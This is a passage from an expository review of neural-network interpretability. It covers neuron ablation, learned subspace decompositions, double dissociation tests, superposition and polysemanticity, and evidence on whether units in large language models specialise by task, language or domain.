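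The effect of ablating a single neuron in a large model may be too small to measure. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) ablated neurons in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The median effect of one neuron was about a quarter of the smallest effect the measurement could resolve. When Mishra repeated the measurement on different data, the rankings of single neurons correlated at only 0.06, but the rankings of groups of 100 neurons correlated at 0.78.

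Mishra also ablated 50 such groups and compared the effect of ablating each group with the sum of its members' separate effects. The two had opposite signs in 90% of the groups, which Mishra attributes to neurons cancelling one another. Such cancellation would resemble the relation between AB and AC. However, the separate effects were below the measurement limit, and their sum was negative in all 50 groups, so a small systematic error could produce the same result.

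### Looking for directions instead of units

Subspace methods drop the assumption that functions line up with units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, multiply the hidden activity h by a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks: one for function A, one for function B, and a residual for everything else. They compare three kinds of matrix, each more flexible than the one before:

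- A permutation only reorders the units. It can separate the functions only if they use different units.
- An orthogonal matrix rotates the activity without changing any distances or angles. The directions for A and B need not line up with units, but they must be perpendicular to each other.
- A general invertible matrix can also stretch and shear the activity, so the directions for A and B may meet at any angle. Saha and colleagues limit how unevenly it may stretch different directions.

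A small example shows why the last step can matter. Suppose two units have activities m + c and c, where m is the evidence about motion and c the evidence about colour. Later weights read colour from the second unit and motion from the difference between the two. Removing motion without disturbing colour requires removing the horizontal direction, (1, 0), while removing colour without disturbing motion requires removing the diagonal, (1, 1). These directions are 45 degrees apart, so a rotation can't have both as axes, but an invertible matrix can.

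For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train Q so that a linear readout can perform task A from block A and task B from block B. They then set one block to zero at every time step, transform the activity back, and let the network continue. The separation succeeds if removing A impairs only task A and removing B impairs only task B. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. The index for it is

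DDI = smaller of the two intended drops − larger of the two unintended drops

with negative values set to zero.

One of their tasks is a two-context problem. The network sees noisy motion and colour together, and a cue determines which one it must report. The ten networks used tanh units and answered 87.2% of trials correctly in both contexts. After an ablation along learned linear directions, the averages were:

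| Removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the unintended drops are 3.6 and 2.6. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so a perfect separation would have an index of at most about 0.37. Permutations and rotations gave values near zero, so the two functions were separable only along oblique directions.

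Saha and colleagues also trained networks on 11 tasks at once and examined two that share no computation. One requires responding opposite to a stimulus, and the other requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli. For the unit-level split, they ranked the units by fractional task variance.

| Decomposition | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
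| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A learned permutation raised the tanh network's score only to 0.08. The tanh network's units are therefore not very modular, but its directions are clearly separated, as one would expect from the previous section's argument about rotated codes. In the softplus network, silencing groups of units already separates the tasks fairly well.

Every rotation is an invertible matrix, so the best linear decomposition can't be worse than the best orthogonal one. The drop from 0.73 to 0.70 in the softplus network must therefore come from the training of Q. Because that training does not optimise the index directly, small differences between the levels mean little.

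Saha and colleagues could not separate tasks that share a computation. They paired a task of choosing the stronger stimulus with a version that adds a delay, and with a version in which a cue determines which stimuli count. The linear index did not exceed about 0.05 for either pair. Tasks can thus share so much processing that it is impossible to remove one without the other, even with flexible directions.

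### Vision and language models

In pretrained models, Saha and colleagues looked for separate directions for content and style in images, and for grammar and meaning in sentences. They trained Q on examples that matched in one respect and differed in the other, such as the same scene in two artistic styles or a sentence and its paraphrase.

They then searched each block for the nearest neighbours of a test example. For images, they divided the share of correct matches in the intended block by the share in the other block, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. For sentences, they subtracted the other block's accuracy from the intended block's and divided the difference by the intended block's accuracy, so 0 means no separation and 1 means complete separation.

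| Decomposition | Style, Swin-Base | Content, Swin-Base | Grammar, GPT-2 XL | Meaning, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Linear | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

(Swin-Base is an image model. The language scores count only the single nearest neighbour.)

Most of the other image models showed the same order, but in the ResNet family the ratios stayed below 1.3 even with linear matrices.

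These tests show that the information is separable, but they do not show that the models use it separately. In the motion and colour networks, a regression found one direction that predicted the motion evidence and another that predicted the colour evidence, each accounting for about three quarters of the variance. Yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues did not run the corresponding ablations in the vision and language models.

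### What a learned decomposition can create

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, nonlinear maps made randomly initialised language models appear to implement an algorithm for a grammatical task with 100% accuracy. Such a match is no evidence of what a network has learned, so restricting the maps to linear ones is essential to the method.

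Linear maps are much safer, and Saha and colleagues tested theirs for this problem. In the motion and colour networks, matrices trained on the true answers scored 0.26. Random matrices that stretched the activity by the same amounts as the learned ones scored 0.001, and matrices trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. Flexibility alone therefore does not produce the dissociation.

Some of the reported values may be too high. During training, Saha and colleagues kept the version of Q with the largest estimated ablation effects. The linear scores of 0.70 and 0.47 also equal the highest values in their comparison of block sizes and stretching limits.

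Interpretation is harder still if the functions have separate outputs, as in the network that Jarvis and colleagues trained. Let v₁ and v₂ be the output weights for "yellow" and "lives in trees". As long as one is not a multiple of the other, an invertible matrix can map the hidden activity h to coordinates that include v₁·h and v₂·h. Setting v₁·h to zero removes "yellow" and leaves "lives in trees" unchanged, and setting v₂·h to zero does the reverse. This double dissociation exists in any such network, even one with random hidden units, so it isn't evidence about the strategy. The recurrent tasks avoid this problem because they share their outputs.

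Removing a direction can also produce activity that never occurs in normal operation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this risk. For example, units P and Q have activities of 1 and 3 for the salmon in context A. Removing the diagonal direction, (1, 1), leaves −1 and 1, but a ReLU unit can't have a negative activity. The later layers then receive input of a kind they never received in training.

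Related problems arise when researchers copy activity from one input to another instead of removing it. In distributed alignment search, they train a subspace so that copying it changes the output as desired. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines why copying such a subspace often changes the output more than copying the entire hidden state. In one language model, copying a single learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input.

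Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. Training objectives that reward a larger effect favour such parts, and most of the excess disappeared when the objective was instead to match the effect of the whole.

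A network with shared pathways naturally contains parts of this kind. Suppose the canary appears in context C, and we copy in hidden activity from context A. The output for "lives in trees" is zero in both contexts, so copying the whole hidden layer does not change it. But copying only AB's activity raises the output by 1/3, because BC stays on and AC alone no longer suppresses the property fully. A researcher who saw only this increase could mistake AB for a group dedicated to context B. Also copying the whole layer for comparison, as Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend, would prevent this mistake.

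### Which methods can tell the strategies apart

Fractional task variance can make the AC and BC units look specific to A and B, although both are also active in C. The double dissociation test can mislead in the same way. In the shared three-context network, silencing AC damages the canary's outputs in A but not in B, while silencing BC damages them in B but not in A. If an answer counts as correct only when all three properties are on the right side of 0.5, the double dissociation index for the canary is 1, the highest possible value.

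The table below compares the expected results of three idealised strategies, leaving out the common pathway. The entries follow from the definitions and arithmetic above.

| Method | One group of units per context | Shared groups AB, AC and BC | Separate directions, all units on in every context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate of a single unit | On in one context | On in two contexts | On in all three |
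| Clusters of gates | Three, each for one context | Three, each for two contexts | One |
| Silencing a group of units | Damages one context | Damages two contexts | Usually damages all three |
| Double dissociation of A and B by units | Yes | Yes | No |
| Double dissociation of A and B by learned directions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Gates, clusters and ablations across all contexts distinguish the shared groups of units from context-specific ones, but a double dissociation between two contexts does not, whether it is tested in units or in directions. Saha and colleagues leave open whether their method extends to more than two functions. Such an extension would be valuable here because, with a separate block for each of three contexts, one could test whether removing a block impairs performance only in its own context or in a second one as well.

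## Do units in large language models specialise by task?

Some units do specialise, though rarely for one task alone. Researchers have found units that matter mainly for one language or one type of reasoning, but also units that several languages share. Most of this research is on a model's feed-forward layers, which process each word or word fragment (token) after an attention layer has brought in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward layer resembles the small networks of the previous sections, with one layer of hidden units and a linear readout. The largest models studied have more than two million of these hidden units.

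### Mixed selectivity, polysemanticity and superposition

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates polysemanticity with a unit in an image classifier that responded strongly to two unrelated things, lipstick and wild boars. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that neuroscientists usually call such responses mixed selectivity. The two terms are not quite equivalent, however. A unit that is on in contexts A and B is mixed-selective, but few people would call it polysemantic if A and B were two questions about an animal's appearance.

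The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as representing more features than a layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", and its direction is the pattern of activity it adds to the layer. If there are more features than units, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so a readout for one feature also picks up others.

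A single unit can store more than one feature with little error when the features are rare. In Shi, Li and colleagues' smallest example, one unit stores two features as h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both are present and cancel. For p = 0.01, this readout explains 99% of each feature's variance, while a linear readout can never explain more than half.

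Training can produce such codes. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), units shifted from representing one feature to representing several as the features became rarer. In one regime, each of ten features corresponded to a pair of units. Similarly, each context in the three-context network corresponds to a pair of groups.

A shortage of units cannot explain the three-context code, however. For a given item, the activities of groups AB, AC and BC are (1, 1, 0) in A, (1, 0, 1) in B and (0, 1, 1) in C. These are three patterns in three dimensions, and one group per context could store them without any overlap. The overlap even wastes capacity, by a measure that Shi, Li and colleagues take from *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022):

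capacity of a feature = (length of its direction)⁴ / (sum of its squared inner products with all directions, including itself)

Each of the three patterns has a capacity of 4/(4 + 1 + 1), or 2/3, so together they use 2 of the 3 available dimensions. Jarvis and colleagues also gave their network 700 units for only 24 inputs. Learning speed can therefore favour sharing even when the network has many spare units.

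Units can also look polysemantic because the code is rotated relative to them, as in the earlier drawing of implicit modularity. Shi, Li and colleagues do not count this as superposition, because the code's directions do not overlap. So we cannot tell why a unit responds to several things just by listing them.

### Polysemanticity that arises by chance

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) describes another cause, which does not require a shortage of units. The network has at least as many hidden units as features, and it has to reproduce its input, which contains one of n features at a time. An L1 penalty on the hidden activity pushes the network to represent each feature with a single unit, usually the one that happened to start with the strongest weight for it.

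Two features have the same strongest unit with probability 1/m, where m is the number of units. If their weights have the same sign, the features interfere and the stronger one displaces the other. If the signs are opposite, both features can stay, because a ReLU at the output removes the negative values, as in the example with h. With n features, there are about n²/2 pairs, and the expected number of shared units is roughly n²/4m.

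For 256 features, this gives 64 shared units in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096, and simulations closely matched the formula. The expected number falls below one only with more than 16,000 units. But the inputs never contain two features at once. If they did, features with opposite weights in the same unit would cancel, which would create pressure during training to separate them.

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when a network gets wider:

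| Why units are shared | Requires a shortage of units? | Expected effect of adding units |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Yes | Sharing becomes unnecessary once every feature can have its own direction |
| Chance overlap in the initial weights | No | The number of shared units falls in proportion to 1/m |
| Faster learning in shared pathways | No | Sharing persists |

The last row is an inference from the pathway formulas, in which speed depends on the data and the initial weights, not the number of units. It agrees with Driscoll and colleagues' finding that sharing persisted in much larger recurrent networks. The test is harder to apply to a language model because nobody knows how many features it represents.

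Later work accepts chance as one of several causes of polysemanticity and also raises a measurement problem. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that activate a seemingly polysemantic unit may all contain the same word. For instance, a unit that responds to "bank" would appear to represent both finance and rivers. If the word is the item and the surrounding text is the context, the item determines whether such a unit is active.

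### Units for different types of reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models use different units for kinds of thinking that involve different networks in the human brain. The study used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

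They selected the units for each task as follows:

1. Write many pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =".
2. For each unit, calculate (activity on the original prompt − activity on the alternative) × gradient. The gradient measures how strongly the unit's activity affects the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative.
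3. Add up the scores over all pairs and keep the top 0.1% of units, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 units depending on the model.

This method, called attribution patching, estimates the effect of replacing each unit's activity with its activity on the alternative prompt, without running the model separately for every unit.

To compare two tasks, Han and colleagues divided the number of units selected for both by the number selected for at least one (the Jaccard index). They then set the activities of the units selected for one task to their values under the alternative prompt while the model performed a different task, and measured the drop in accuracy.

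| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |
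| **All** | **46** | **12.9%** | **3.0%** | **25.9 points** | **2.5 points** |

The ablation difference was statistically significant for three of the four domains, but not for social reasoning (p = 0.074). When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains. Grouping the tasks by the similarity of their text matched the domains much less closely, so the wording of the prompts did not explain this result well.

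An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their selected units, so most of the selected units differ. Two tasks from different domains share only about 6%, but two random selections of this size would share 0.1%, so some units are useful across domains.

The contrast is strongest among the highest-scoring units. Among the top 5% of units, rather than the top 0.1%, the overlaps were 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. In one 32-billion-parameter model, replacing the top 5% reduced accuracy by 43.0 points within the domain and 16.6 points elsewhere. Specialisation therefore describes a small group of influential units better than it describes the whole layer.

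The size of the accuracy drops also depends on the kind of ablation. In the same 32-billion-parameter model, replacing the units' activity with activity from the alternative prompt reduced accuracy within formal reasoning by 32.9 points, while setting them to zero reduced it by 6.2. Replacement does more harm because activity from the alternative prompt is evidence for the wrong answer. Accuracy in other domains fell by 2.7 and 0.7 points respectively, so the domains remained distinct with either method.

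As a control, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that fails nearly all the reasoning tasks. Only the language tasks formed a clear group. This suggests that the other groups depend on the model's ability to solve the tasks, although GPT-2 also differs from the larger models in size and training.

### Are these units context-specific?

The selected units may not be context-specific as defined in the earlier sections. Attribution patching finds units whose activity differs between two prompts of the same task and affects the answer. A unit that is strongly active throughout arithmetic scores zero if its activity is the same for both prompts. A unit selected only for arithmetic may also be active in social reasoning without affecting the answer there.

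Even so, the domains overlap far less than they would if the model had shared pathways like those in the small networks. If the four domains were contexts and each group of units served all but one of them, any two domains would share two of the four groups, an overlap of 50%. Han and colleagues found 3%. But the comparison is loose because the domains are not contexts in the strict sense. Their tasks use different prompts and require different kinds of answer, so the model rarely has to respond to the same input in conflicting ways.

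Han and colleagues argue that specialisation does not require an energy cost, since the training objective does not penalise active units. They suggest that separate units protect one type of reasoning from updates meant for another. This fits the pathway theory, in which sharing speeds up learning only when the data from different contexts agree. However, they studied models after training and did not test how the specialisation arose.

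The language domain also combines grammar with word meaning, which Saha and colleagues could separate only along directions in the joint activity.

### Languages specialise more than academic subjects

In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) found specialised units for languages but none for academic subjects. They examined 939,008 units in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. One comparison covered English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, and the other covered quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science.

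Armstrong and colleagues calculated each unit's share of activity in a category by dividing its average absolute activity in that category by the sum of its averages in all four. A unit with no preference has a share of 25% in each category. They called a unit selective if its share exceeded 60% in one category.

Between 0.65% and 1.14% of the units were selective for a language or for code. The researchers then silenced the 2% of units with the strongest preference for each category and compared the effect with that of silencing random units. The average log-probability of the correct next token in that category fell by 1.82 to 3.37, equivalent to dividing its probability by about 6 to 29. The effect on the other categories was close to zero.

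No unit was selective for a subject, although a linear classifier could identify the subject from the model's activity with more than 85% accuracy. Silencing a subject's preferred units did at most 2.4 times as much damage to that subject as to the others. The model therefore represents the subject without having a separate set of units for it.

However, the 60% cut-off can't detect structured sharing. A unit equally active in two of four subjects has a 50% share in each, and a unit equally active in three has a 33% share in each. In all three models, 99% of the units had a highest share of 38.8% or less. This rules out a large population of two-subject units, but it doesn't rule out a large population of units active in every subject except one, which is the pattern Jarvis and colleagues found.

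Armstrong and colleagues conclude that specialised units form only where the training data were already separate at the token level. Chinese text and Python code have few tokens in common, while questions about biology and physics share most of their vocabulary and grammar. This explanation is plausible, but they compared existing models and did not vary the training data. The two tests also measured different things, next-token prediction in one and accuracy on multiple-choice questions in the other.

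Even the specialised units had other uses. Silencing the units that preferred code reduced accuracy on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 points more than silencing random units did, although the problems were in English. The name "code units" would therefore describe only part of what they do.

### Units shared by several languages

The choice of languages affects which units look specific to one language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) searched an 8-billion-parameter model for units that serve one language and units that serve a small cluster of languages. Silencing the single-language units had a clear effect on English but only a weak one on Chinese. Of the Chinese language units, 57.6% belonged to a cluster shared with Japanese.

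Armstrong and colleagues did not include Japanese, so a unit for Chinese and Japanese would have looked specific to Chinese in their analysis. Leaving out context C likewise made units AC and BC look specific to one context. The Chinese–Japanese cluster is one of the closest parallels in language models to a unit that is on in some contexts and off in others. Chinese and Japanese presumably share units because the languages have similarities, such as common written characters, whereas pathway AB serves contexts that need not be especially similar.

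*CRANE* (2026) describes language units as selective but not exclusive, because they contribute most to one language but also take part in shared processing. It also warns that activity alone does not establish what a unit does. Selecting units by activity can also hide specialisation. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), the 30% of GPT-2 units most active for positive film reviews overlapped by more than 60% with the 30% most active for negative ones. Many of these units may be active for any film review, whether or not they help to classify it.

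Results also vary between models. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) selected influential units for seven tasks. In two models from the Gemma family, at least 5% of the selected units were shared across tasks. In GPT-OSS-20B, the units for one commonsense task had almost no overlap with those for the other tasks. After removing the units that influenced every task, the researchers could identify units important for individual tasks.

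### Do the same units matter for every example of a task?

A set of units can be specific to a task without explaining how the model solves most examples of it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this on six tasks in five models. For each example, the paper selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. It defined the task's set as the units that appeared in at least half of these selections.

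Silencing a task's own set of units reduced accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 points more than silencing other tasks' sets did, depending on the attribution method. But the task's set typically made up only about 4% of the units selected for a single example, and the other 96% varied from one example to the next. Larger components, such as attention heads and entire feed-forward layers, did recur in most examples, but they were also much the same for every task.

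The two attribution methods also selected mostly different units for the same task. The two sets had a Jaccard index of 0.16, so more than 70% of the units in one set were missing from the other. Han and colleagues used a related method and added up the scores over all examples, which could hide the same kind of variation. Their ablations show that the selected units affect many examples of related tasks, but they don't show that each example depends on the same units.

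### What blocks a direct transfer of the theory

The pathway theory relies on gates that are either on or off and on units that are linear when on. Many current language models, including the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models in these studies, use a different kind of unit:

activity = SiLU(g) × v, with SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

Here g and v are two separate weighted sums of the unit's inputs. SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU that gives small negative outputs for negative g, so the unit has no exact off state. The multiplication makes a greater difference. Suppose g is 1 for the canary and −1 for the salmon, and v is 1 in context A and −1 in context B:

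| | Canary in A | Salmon in A | Canary in B | Salmon in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of one unit | 0.73 | −0.27 | −0.73 | 0.27 |

The unit's activity is positive for the canary in context A and the salmon in context B and negative for the other two inputs, so a single unit solves the XOR problem. No ReLU unit can have such a gate. The average absolute activity is 0.5 in both contexts, so Armstrong and colleagues' measure would show no preference for either. A network of such units could handle contexts without dividing its units into pathways.

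Older language models often use GELU, another smooth version of the ReLU, without the multiplication. According to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, such functions encourage features to line up with single units only to some extent.

Attention gives language models another way to respond to context. In the small networks, every hidden unit receives the item and the context cue directly, and its gate has to combine them. In a language model, attention determines which information from earlier tokens reaches a unit. For a question about the canary's colour, an attention layer can pass on the colour and leave out the habitat. The feed-forward units that follow may then perform the same computation for questions about colour and habitat, even though the model as a whole treats the two contexts differently.

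A language model also has to infer the context from the text. The context may be ambiguous, change within a sentence or consist of several instructions at once. Researchers have to choose the context categories themselves, and adding one can change a unit's classification from context-specific to shared, as the Japanese example shows.

The number of gating patterns is a further obstacle, because a matching gated linear network is informative only if it needs just a few pathways with constant gates. Twenty groups of units that switch on and off independently already give more than a million combinations. The low overlap between examples of the same task suggests that language models use many combinations, although this overlap is based on attribution scores, which measure a unit's influence on the answer and not whether it is on.

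Existing studies also tend to change the subject matter along with the task, which makes it hard to tell gating by item from gating by context. A closer test of the theory would be to ask a language model three or more questions about the same set of items, such as the colour, habitat and sound of each animal. Researchers could select the units that matter for each question, silence them group by group and measure how much performance drops on every question. This would distinguish units that serve one question from units that serve all but one, whatever activation function the model uses.
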